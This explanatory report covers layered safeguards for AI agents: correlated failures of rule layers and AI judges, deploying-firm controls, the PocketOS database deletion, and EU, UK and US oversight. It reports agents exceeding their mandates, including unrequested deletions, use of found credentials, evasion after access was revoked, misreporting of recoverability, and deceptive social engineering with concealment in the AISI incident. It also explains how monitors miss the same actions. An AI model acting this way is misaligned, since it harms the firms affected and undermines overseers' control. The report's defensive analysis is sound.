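| Haiku, Opus and Sonnet | 26 | 1.5 | 32 | 1.5 |
| All four judges | 5 | 1.8 | 19 | 1.7 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.3 | 2 | 2.8 |

Adding Sonnet as a third judge reduced the joint misses only from 29 to 26. GPT-5.5 appears to have helped much more, cutting them from 26 to 5, but 8 of those 21 extra catches were requests for a human decision. It chose "review" for 47 of the 560 actions, which gives it a miss rate of 1.4% if somebody competent answers every request and 9.8% if nobody does. Yang found that five conclusions reversed depending on whether a review counted as a catch, and counting it as one favoured the judge that deferred most often each time.

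The rule layer's contribution is clearest when no human is available. In that setting, the three Anthropic judges failed to stop 32 actions between them. The rule layer stopped 28 of these and GPT-5.5 stopped 13, even though GPT-5.5 was more accurate on its own.

Using judges from different companies helped less than one might hope. Yang also tested a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on two of the three collections of actions. Its pairings with each of the other four judges scored between 1.3 and 1.4 layers, about the same as a pair of Anthropic models. Its pairing with the rules scored 1.8.

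Making one check more accurate also did not necessarily improve the whole set. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting review as a miss. But when Yang combined the rule layer with any three of the judges, the set with the improved layer caught no action that the set with the original layer missed. A firm that looked only at the rule layer's score would have counted the pack as a clear success.

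The actions in these tests were fixed in advance, and nobody was trying to beat the checks. An opponent who studied the rules and the judges could look for actions that get past both, and Yang warns that a score near 2 is no assurance against that.

Most of the test also favored the rules. Yang's earlier work produced both the rule layer and all three collections. The developers used one collection to tune the rules and added more rules when another exposed gaps. The layer missed only about 6% of the bad actions in those two collections. In the third, which covers subjects that the standard rules do not target, it missed 52.9%. Even if two checks fail independently, one with that miss rate lets through about half of the bad actions the other misses.

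The evidence for independence is also weaker than it looks from the headline figures. The data did not meet Yang's criteria for declaring the rules and the judges independent, although the test detected no correlation between them. The gap between the two kinds of pair was clear only when Yang pooled all three collections. On a collection from another research team, where every check missed most of the bad actions, the rules and judges were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

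The "two layers" result therefore applies best when the rule layer is checking the kind of action it was designed for. The judges' part of the calculation may also change, because frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026).

### Why separate checks make the same mistakes

Engineers met this problem long before they had AI judges. One proposal for making software more reliable was to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions at once and take a majority vote. The method assumes that programs from separate teams fail independently. In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, put that to the test. (This is the same Nancy Leveson who later described safety as a set of control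 loops.)

Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing it among themselves. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After passing 200 preliminary tests, the programs ran on a million randomly generated cases. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed at once.

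The students had not copied from each other. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault turned up in programs from both universities. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0° or 180°, and more than one student handled only one of those cases. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake. They noted that their result came from a single application, and concluded that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

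Advocates of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson defended their work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The same pattern has since appeared with AI coding agents. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to such agents, varying the agent software, the model and the programming language. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the preliminary tests. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

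Programs written by different coding agents often made the same mistakes. In 87 of the 158 pairs where both programs failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same cases. Many of the programs used the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote across every possible trio of the 48 programs. But one program failed 10,469 times, accounting for more than half of all the single-program failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. A majority vote can overrule one bad program, but it helps much less on a case that most of the programs get wrong, and the worst trio still failed 419 times.

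In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a wider test, with 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. Voting among three or five programs delivered only 43% to 44% of the improvement it would have delivered if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Mixing models helped more than changing the language or the wording of the prompt.

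These are experiments on majority votes, whereas a single runtime check can usually stop an action alone, so the percentages don't transfer to checks on agents. The reason for the overlap does. Let m₁(x) be the chance that the first check misses a particular bad action x, and m₂(x) the chance that the second does. Even if neither check influences the other, their joint miss rate over all bad actions is:

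joint miss rate = p₁ × p₂ + Cov(m₁, m₂)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when actions that are hard for one check tend to be hard for the other. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee worked this out for software in 1985, and Ghanem applies it to AI systems that write and check code.

Suppose, for example, that nine in ten bad actions are easy to catch, and each of two judges misses 4% of them. The remaining tenth are hard, and each judge misses 70% of those. Each judge then misses 10.6% of all bad actions, so multiplying the two rates gives an expected joint miss rate of 1.1%. But both judges will miss 49% of the hard actions (0.7 × 0.7) and 0.16% of the easy ones, or 5.0% overall. These numbers are invented, but they are close to what Yang measured for two judges. The example doesn't assume that the models share training data or have any hidden link.

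Shared training may well make the overlap worse. Ghanem argues that models trained on similar text learn similar patterns of what is normal, so one model tends to fail to detect the errors another tends to make. Yang could not separate this effect from that of plain difficulty. Difficulty accounted for an estimated 32% to 62% of the judges' overlap, depending on the method, and Yang does not treat the rest as proof of a shared flaw.

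A single outside condition can also defeat several checks at once, which reliability engineers call a common-cause failure. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a system that had been tripled for safety. In the retailer's case, if the word "old" in the volume's name misleads the agent, it may well also mislead the reviewing model and the person who approves the deletion, since all three read the same label. An access limit that forbids deletion would still work, because it does not depend on what anyone believes about the volume.

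### Choosing the next check

Yang recommends choosing checks that work in different ways and testing them together. A firm can run a few hundred known bad actions through all its checks and count how many get past every one. It should include actions unlike those it considered when writing its rules, and also harmless actions, to see how much work false alarms will create for the human reviewer. Even a few hundred bad actions may be too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. Yang's five checks together missed only 2 of 560, which leaves a wide range of possible values for the true rate.

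The test also goes out of date, so Ghanem advises repeating it whenever either model in a pair changes. A firm might not notice such a change. Yang asked for one version of Opus and received another in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was a log field naming the model used. The substitutions were more common in the collection that was hardest for the rule layer.

A second reviewing model is probably not worth adding for the retailer, which already has rules and one reviewing model. It would mostly miss the same actions as the first and hold up more harmless work. Removing the agent's permission to delete volumes, or keeping every deleted volume for a month, would protect last year's orders even if every reviewer wrongly approved their deletion. Progent, one of the systems Yang cites, sets more precise limits by tying an agent's privileges to particular tools and the arguments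 it passes to them. Yang found no study of whether limits like these fail on the same actions as later checks.

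## What the deploying firm controls

The firm that deploys the agent controls both of the measures that would have saved the retailer's orders. It decides which accounts the agent uses, which machines the agent works on and who can switch it off. The firm can also give an agent far more access than it intended and not find out until something breaks.

### Access, copies and someone who can stop the work

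A credential is something a program presents to show that it has permission to act, such as a password or a token (a long string of characters that works like a key). An agent can use any credential it can read, including an old one in a forgotten file, like the payroll password in the retailer's configuration files. Firms tend to think only of the credentials they gave the agent. An agent that runs commands on an engineer's laptop may have most of the engineer's access.

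The usual remedy is to give the agent its own account with only the permissions its work requires, and to keep every other credential off the machine. If an agent uses an engineer's token, the log will show the engineer's name. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, Aaron Rose of Check Point recommends separate accounts and a live record of what each agent does. Check Point sells security products, but firms have long treated human staff the same way.

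Revoking one credential may not stop an agent that can access others. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected reports from the social network X of AI systems misbehaving. In one report, an operator revoked an agent's access to the chat service Discord, and the agent took over another agent's account and kept posting.

Firms that write software usually keep a test copy, called a staging environment, alongside the live "production" system that customers use. This protects customers only if nothing in the test copy can change the live system. If the same access token works for both, an agent assigned to the test copy can delete the live database. A backup protects against an errant agent only if the agent has no credential that can delete it. In practice, that means keeping the backup in a separate account, preferably with another company.

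Whoever receives the alerts needs the authority to stop the work without asking permission, and a reliable way to do so. Typing "stop" into the conversation may not work. Another report in the collection describes an agent that deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. Ending the program or cancelling its credentials doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

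Even a good off switch may be too slow. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that an agent running in Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If it worked at a steady pace, someone who stopped it after one minute would still have lost almost 29,000 files.

### Preventing a deletion or making it reversible

A firm can prevent an agent from deleting data by withholding the permission, or it can make the deletion reversible. Prevention is better when it works, but the firm has to foresee which permission will cause trouble. Reversibility also covers mistakes that nobody foresaw. Many cloud companies offer a "soft delete", which hides the data at once but erases it only after a set period. That gives the firm hours or days, rather than seconds, to catch the deletion.

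The length of the period should depend on how soon somebody will notice. Forty-eight hours is plenty for a database that the whole business uses, but the retailer might not look for "reports-old" until the end of the quarter.

Some of an agent's actions can't be undone. If an agent emails the salary table to a supplier, a backup of the table won't retract the email, so the firm has to rely on withholding access or requiring approval. Even when a firm can restore lost data, its customers still have to go without it in the meantime, as a small American company found in April 2026.

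### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Rental businesses, mostly car rental companies, use PocketOS's software to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. PocketOS's engineers used Cursor, an AI coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the company rented its servers from Railway, a cloud host. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of what happened.

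The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it came across a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It used a token it had found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed volume deletion. The agent sent one request, and in nine seconds Railway's system accepted the token and, without asking for confirmation, deleted the volume that held the live database, along with the backups attached to it.

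Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, the most recent it could recover by itself. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon, which was Friday 24 April. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* give the same date. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would wrongly put the deletion on Saturday.

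The accounts disagree more seriously about how much data PocketOS lost. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports "significant data loss" and mentions no recovery. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that restoring from the three-month-old backup left gaps, but also quotes Railway as saying it had restored the data. The gaps still existed on Saturday, when Crane wrote the post that most of the coverage relies on. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and on Sunday Crane announced that the data had been recovered. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer has all of its data back.

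PocketOS probably lost no data permanently, but it went without three months of records for most of a weekend. Cooper told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. It did not happen on Friday, and Railway's Sarah Bedell told Chandler that much of the delay was because a support engineer thought somebody was already working on the ticket.

### What each company could have stopped

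Four companies had a chance to prevent this, or at least to make it harmless.

Anthropic could have trained the model to leave a stray token alone and to ask before doing anything irreversible. Opus 4.6's attempts to leave its sandbox in Anthropic's later tests suggest that this is hard to train. Crane stressed that PocketOS had paid for the best model on the market. This was nearly true, since Opus 4.6 had been Anthropic's flagship until the middle of that month. A newer model might not have saved the database either. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. ABC News and Live Science asked Anthropic for comment on PocketOS, but neither article includes a reply.

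Cursor could have held the command until a person approved it. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising guardrails that "can stop shell executions or tool calls" that might destroy a production environment. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, a critique of Crane's post, interprets the documentation more narrowly, as saying that Cursor blocks unsafe operations by its own tools and asks for approval each time it uses another company's tool, unless the user has exempted that tool. The rule for other companies' tools may not apply here, because the agent sent the request with curl, a general command for contacting web services, instead of Railway's special tool for agents. Neither account explains which setting let that command run. ABC News asked Cursor for comment too but printed none, so Cursor's share of the responsibility is the hardest to judge.

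PocketOS could have kept the token where the agent couldn't read it and kept recent backups with another company. Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups. The Daily WTF also blames PocketOS, for leaving a key lying around and not understanding how its backups worked. Railway had stated in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. In its article *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI*, the Freedom of the Press Foundation blames the loss partly on a decision to give the agent access to production. If Crane's account is right, nobody at PocketOS made that decision, and the company put the agent to work in staging and overlooked the token. That would be more worrying for other firms, because they could do the same without knowing.

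Railway could have delayed the deletion. Its web dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the older programming interface that the agent used deleted them at once. Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, but within days Railway also changed its own system so that deletions through that interface, including the deletion of backups, wait 48 hours.

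Crane wrote that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Railway's Abdelwahab replied that the company offers narrower ones, down to a single project, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. He conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. A Daily WTF writer tried the process and found that even the narrowest token could do anything within one environment. If PocketOS had chosen the narrowest token that could change the live system's domains, that token could still have deleted the live volume.

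Crane also wants hosts to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as a text message to a person. The Daily WTF is sceptical, because a program with valid credentials has normally been set up to do what it asks, and most cloud hosts offer no such step. A 48-hour delay before a deletion becomes permanent largely avoids this dispute. Automated programs could still delete volumes without waiting, and Crane, who noticed the loss within minutes, would have had until Sunday afternoon to undo it.

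### Why the agent's confession explains little

Much of the publicity came from the agent's reply when Crane asked why it had deleted the volume. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presented this as the agent going on the record. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, also told ITPro that the explanation was revealing.

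A language model writes such an answer after the event, from the text it has been given. Here that text included the rules, the command, the news that the database was gone and a question from an upset user, so the model was likely to write an apology listing the broken rules whatever had caused the deletion. The Daily WTF points out that the model could list those rules simply because they were in its context, and suggests that the right question could make it confess to something it hadn't done. Live Science adds that agents may also write what seems likely to appease the user.

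The confession is also too sweeping. The rule quoted in it forbids destructive "git commands", which are commands to a system that tracks versions of code, and deleting a cloud volume is not one. The agent plainly exceeded its mandate, since nobody had asked for a deletion, but it may not have broken that rule as written. Anyone who took the confession at face value might conclude that the model ignores clear prohibitions, when part of the problem could be that the prohibition didn't mention cloud storage.

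The command that Crane and Railway both published confirms what the agent did, but not whether it "guessed", as it confessed. Reasoning that the agent wrote before it acted would be better evidence than the confession, though still imperfect. Replays like those Anthropic ran after its own incidents would be better still. If a clearer label on the volume or a rule about cloud storage stopped the deletions in replays, PocketOS would learn much more than it could from an apology. Guccione's conclusion that this was a failure of access control doesn't depend on the confession.

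### The failures that recur

Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* how, in July 2025, an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would be impossible. He tried one anyway and recovered the data.

In the DataTalks.Club case, which Chandler summarises, the developer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to build a new website on infrastructure shared with a live course platform. The agent created duplicate resources by mistake, tried to remove them and deleted the platform's whole production database. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe what looks like the same case, in which one "terraform destroy" command removed the servers and two and a half years of student submissions. (Terraform is a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure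 from written descriptions.)

| Case | What was meant to hold the agent back | How the data came back |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | An instruction to change nothing | The user tried a rollback that the agent had called impossible |
| DataTalks.Club, early 2026 | A person's review of Terraform commands, which the owner had left to the agent | Amazon's cloud division restored it within 24 hours, after the owner paid for faster support |
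| PocketOS, April 2026 | Written rules and a separate staging environment | Railway restored it from off-site backups two days later |

In all three cases the agent could reach live data, and nothing outside the model stopped the deletion once the agent chose it. The owners also had a poor idea of what they could recover. Lemkin was told he had no working rollback when he did, and Crane didn't know for a weekend that Railway held another copy. Two of the three depended on a cloud company's support staff to get their data back.

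These cases are well known partly because the owners publicised them, so they may not be typical. Still, similar reports have continued. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* is about an agent that somebody had given access to a production server.

### What a count of 698 incidents can show

Chandler cites the PocketOS deletion alongside a count of 698 incidents by Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation. They searched X for posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, used words suggesting misbehaviour or alarm, and included an image or a link to a conversation, and found 3,391,950. One language model discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored these from 0 to 9 on how strongly they suggested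 "scheming" (which the researchers define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals) or related behaviour. It scored 895 posts at 5 or higher, and removing duplicates left 698 incidents.

Of these, 516 scored exactly 5 and only 30 scored 7 or more. A 5 means the post contains clear evidence of something that looks like misalignment or concealment, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor, or the post's credibility is in some doubt. On 52 test posts, the model agreed with the human reviewers' consensus slightly better than the two reviewers agreed with each other, so the scoring is reasonably consistent. But nobody investigated most of the incidents. The total also includes chatbots that invented results or lied about finishing a task, so it is not a count of agents misusing their access.

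Above all, the count can't show how often agents exceed their mandates, because nobody knows how many tasks X users' agents carried out in those five months. It also leaves out the firms whose controls worked. A company whose cloud account blocks an agent's attempt to delete something may never notice, and has little reason to post a screenshot if it does.

Growth over time is a little more informative. Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold, so general chatter about misbehaving AI does not explain the rise. Greater use of agents could explain it, or more people posting good evidence. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) and OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) both report that the centre's Loss of Control Observatory later logged more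 than 300 cases in July 2026, almost double June's total. June's total must have been well below the 319 of February and March. Either reports fell during the spring or the method changed, so the two sets of figures don't show a steady rise.

The collection establishes that these failures happen outside laboratories, and its examples help a firm decide what to guard against. One agent, asked to set up a demonstration account, used stored credentials to write a paid subscription directly into the live database. The researchers found that most of the harm was limited or easy to reverse, and they credit this to backups, version control and the fact that agents still work mainly with code and data.

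### How much to expect of a small firm

The case for making the deploying firm the main layer is that it grants the access and knows what the work is for. Anthropic could not have known that PocketOS had left a domain token in an unrelated file, and Railway could not tell from a valid request that the task concerned staging. The firm can also act without understanding the model. Grigorev changed nothing about Claude Code after losing the course database, but he switched on deletion protection, put backups in more places and began testing every day that they could be restored. These measures should protect equally well against mistakes by the next model or by a human engineer.

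A firm like PocketOS cannot inspect much of what it depends on. It cannot test how Opus 4.6 behaves when a credential fails, and it could easily have learned from Railway's dashboard that deletions take 48 hours without suspecting that another route had no delay. "I thought we were protected," Crane told ABC News. Railway had documented the risk to the backups, but a small company uses dozens of services and will not read all the documentation for each one before deploying an agent. Larger firms have more people to watch their agents, though OpenAI still failed to act on alerts before the Hugging Face break-in.

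This objection seems right about defaults. Railway's engineers protected all their customers by changing one interface. Leaving each customer to find and work around the same gap would have taken far more work and succeeded less often. PocketOS could not have made that change itself, whatever legal duties it owed the car rental companies.

Not knowing how the model reasons or how Railway deletes volumes is a much weaker excuse for how PocketOS handled the token and the backups. Without knowing either, PocketOS could have stored a nightly copy of its database with another company, using a credential that no agent could read. The copy would not have prevented the deletion, but on Saturday morning the rental companies would have been missing about a day of reservations instead of three months.

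## What regulators and courts can catch

No regulator could have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's database, because it took nine seconds and no public body watches a small company's agents as they work. Regulators and courts rarely stop a particular action themselves, but they push firms to do so by requiring checks in advance or making firms pay for leaving them out.

A legislature can set duties before anything goes wrong, such as keeping logs or naming someone who can switch an agent off, and auditors can test whether firms comply. If firms must report incidents, the regulator learns of failures they might prefer to keep quiet and can then order them to restrict or withdraw a system. Fines and damages come last, but a firm that expects them has a reason to build checks now.

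The closest a regulator can come to shutting off an AI system is to order its withdrawal. The order comes far too late to stop the action that prompted it, but every copy of a model has the same flaws, so withdrawing the system after the first break-in may still prevent many more.

### European duties on firms that use agents

The European Union has put many of these duties into one law, the AI Act. It calls the developer a "provider" and the deploying firm a "deployer". It sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, which include those used for hiring, education, migration and access to essential services, and those built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules.

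Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to follow the system's instructions for use, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended text. Deployers must also assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The provider indicates what oversight the system needs, and the deployer decides how to organise its staff to supply it.

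Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell the provider and the authorities about risks and incidents, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the deployer is legally required to suspend use of the system if using it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for those built into regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

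Even then, they will miss many agents. A system counts as high-risk mainly because of the field it works in, and an agent outside those fields can still do great damage if it has a password it shouldn't have. An agent that ranks the retailer's job applicants would probably be high-risk, but the agent that investigates late sales reports probably would not, even though it could delete last year's orders.

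### European powers over developers

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which power most agents. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The Commission says the office can evaluate models, request information and corrective measures, and impose sanctions. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

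The AI Office seems able to take a model off the market. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also says the Office can ultimately restrict or recall dangerous models on the EU market. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry disagrees, and told MLex (2026) that fines are the Office's strongest power. He argues more convincingly that a restriction may achieve little if people can still reach the model over the internet.

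The Commission made its first regulatory move under the Act in August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests covered security, outside testing and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that one question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

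Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report as saying that proceedings could open in December or slip to January, and that officials wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

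If proceedings open in December, they will start more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has released new models since then. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can answer a restriction by saying it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He would rather regulators spelled out what they can require, perhaps including limits on a model's internet access until its developer has dealt with the safety problems. Such limits seem more useful than a recall, because a blocked connection takes effect as quickly as the agent acts.

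### Whether the AI Act covers a model in testing

The investigations may depend on whether an exemption in the AI Act applies. The Act does not cover research, testing and development on models that nobody has placed on the market or put into service. Real-world testing is not exempt, but MLex points out that it is unclear what happens when a model leaves a supposedly sealed test and affects real systems. The companies' agents broke into real organisations during tests that were not meant to take place in the real world.

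A narrow reading of the exemption could bring such cases under the Act. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the exemption covers only what happens before any deployment, whether inside or outside the company. It would then cover training a model but not using it in the company's own business. The Commission told MLex that internal use, including testing of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing a model on the market. It has also said that a provider's duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired.

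These arguments partly conflict, since Apollo Research would exempt the pre-training that the Commission says is covered. There is also a serious textual argument against them. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product enters the market or goes into service. Apollo Research acknowledges that the Act's scope provision mentions placing general-purpose models on the market but does not directly mention putting them into service, so a developer could argue that purely internal use triggers no duties.

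The dispute matters most for models that a company never sells. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in, and argues that such models may still fall under the Act. That reading seems to fit the Act's purpose, because an organisation suffers the same harm whether or not the model that broke into it was on sale, and developers tend to have their most capable models in-house first.

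But the Commission intends to decide case by case, which developers can't easily plan around. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said this approach was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks the EU would have to update the law if the exemption turned out to cover these incidents.

### How regulators find out

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not reveal that its agents were responsible until five days later. Arnold and Llerena (2026) use the case in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* to argue for better rules on sharing information. OpenAI also informed the AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report on this incident but may not require one on the next.

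Firms may also fail to file the reports they are required to file. In May, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes Ruby software. According to Soares, Brussels has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit the report the Act required.

Regulators can't rely on victims to report these intrusions. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion by its models. A reporting rule therefore has to apply to the company whose agent broke in. It will work only if that company searches its records thoroughly, since even Anthropic's first search missed an incident.

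### British regulators and existing law

British regulators are starting from the laws they already have. On 30 October 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commission and the communications regulator Ofcom published a joint statement through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), where they coordinate their work. The statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), outlines how existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to personal AI agents.

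On this approach, an agent's autonomy does not reduce the deploying organisation's responsibility, because the organisation already had its duties and has only changed how it carries them out. A bank that must get a customer's consent before moving money must still get it if an agent makes the transfer. On 16 November the regulators followed up with a letter to ministers setting out what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market (DRCF, 2026).

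Relying on existing law avoids a wait until December 2027, but each regulator deals only with its own part of the problem. If an agent deleted a British car rental company's bookings, the Information Commission might take an interest because the bookings contain personal data. Its rules, however, were not written to specify where a small firm should keep its tokens.

### A public body's own agents

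Public bodies also deploy agents and can fail to control them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, ran a cyber security challenge 122 times on seven models in July 2026. In ten runs, agents went beyond the scope of the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI's own account is in its *Incident Report*.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent also left messages on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it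 left there.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The institute, as the deploying organisation, responded quickly to the alert, but the activity had begun on 25 July. In the meantime, a maintainer had refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it had opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute found that the activity caused no real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

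The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access to find out what the models could do, so this was not an escape. For the same reason, it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous behaviour. It had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough. It had general security monitoring but no system that watched the evaluation as it ran. It also had not told the agents to avoid social engineering, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training.

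The institute had also misconfigured the task prompt in some runs, which made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the intended scope. As in Anthropic's tests, this may have encouraged the agents to overstep. It can't be the whole explanation, since some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed.

Despite its expertise, the institute relied too much on the model's dispositions and too little on runtime checks. It is now adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test, and it plans an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Other public bodies will face the same problem. Benifei says the EU's AI Office can obtain access to models and run its own evaluations. While it runs one, the office is also a deploying organisation.

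### American enforcement and voluntary commitments

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), says it is too early for new laws. He wants the FTC to use its existing consumer protection powers against companies whose agents cause harm. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes Ferguson's remarks at a Reuters event on 25 September, where he objected to describing agents as if they were people. When a tool does what somebody told it to do, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He sees such descriptions as an attempt to shield companies from liability.

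The comparison works well for an agent that carries out a harmful instruction, but less well for one that exceeds its mandate, because nobody told it to do what it did. The company may still be at fault for giving a dangerous tool too much access, but somebody has to show what the company should have done differently. Ferguson said that audit trails "tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan takes this to mean that firms will in practice need tamper-proof logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied.

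Ferguson has generally been reluctant to act before anyone has shown harm. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, a company whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. He argued that the agency had to prove substantial injury that consumers could not avoid, and the FTC later withdrew the order. A harmless breach like the one in Emily's inbox would probably fail that test. Break-ins are more likely to meet it, and the FTC has reportedly opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR that covers the safety controls on agents.

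Hacking law may be of limited help when an AI agent breaks into a computer. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute, requires a person to have intentionally accessed a computer. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that civil and criminal hacking laws are poorly equipped to extend liability to agents' actions. An employee who broke into Hugging Face would have had the required intent, but when an agent does so during a test, prosecutors might find nobody who intended the access. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, also contrasts the clear answer for people with the lack of one for agents.

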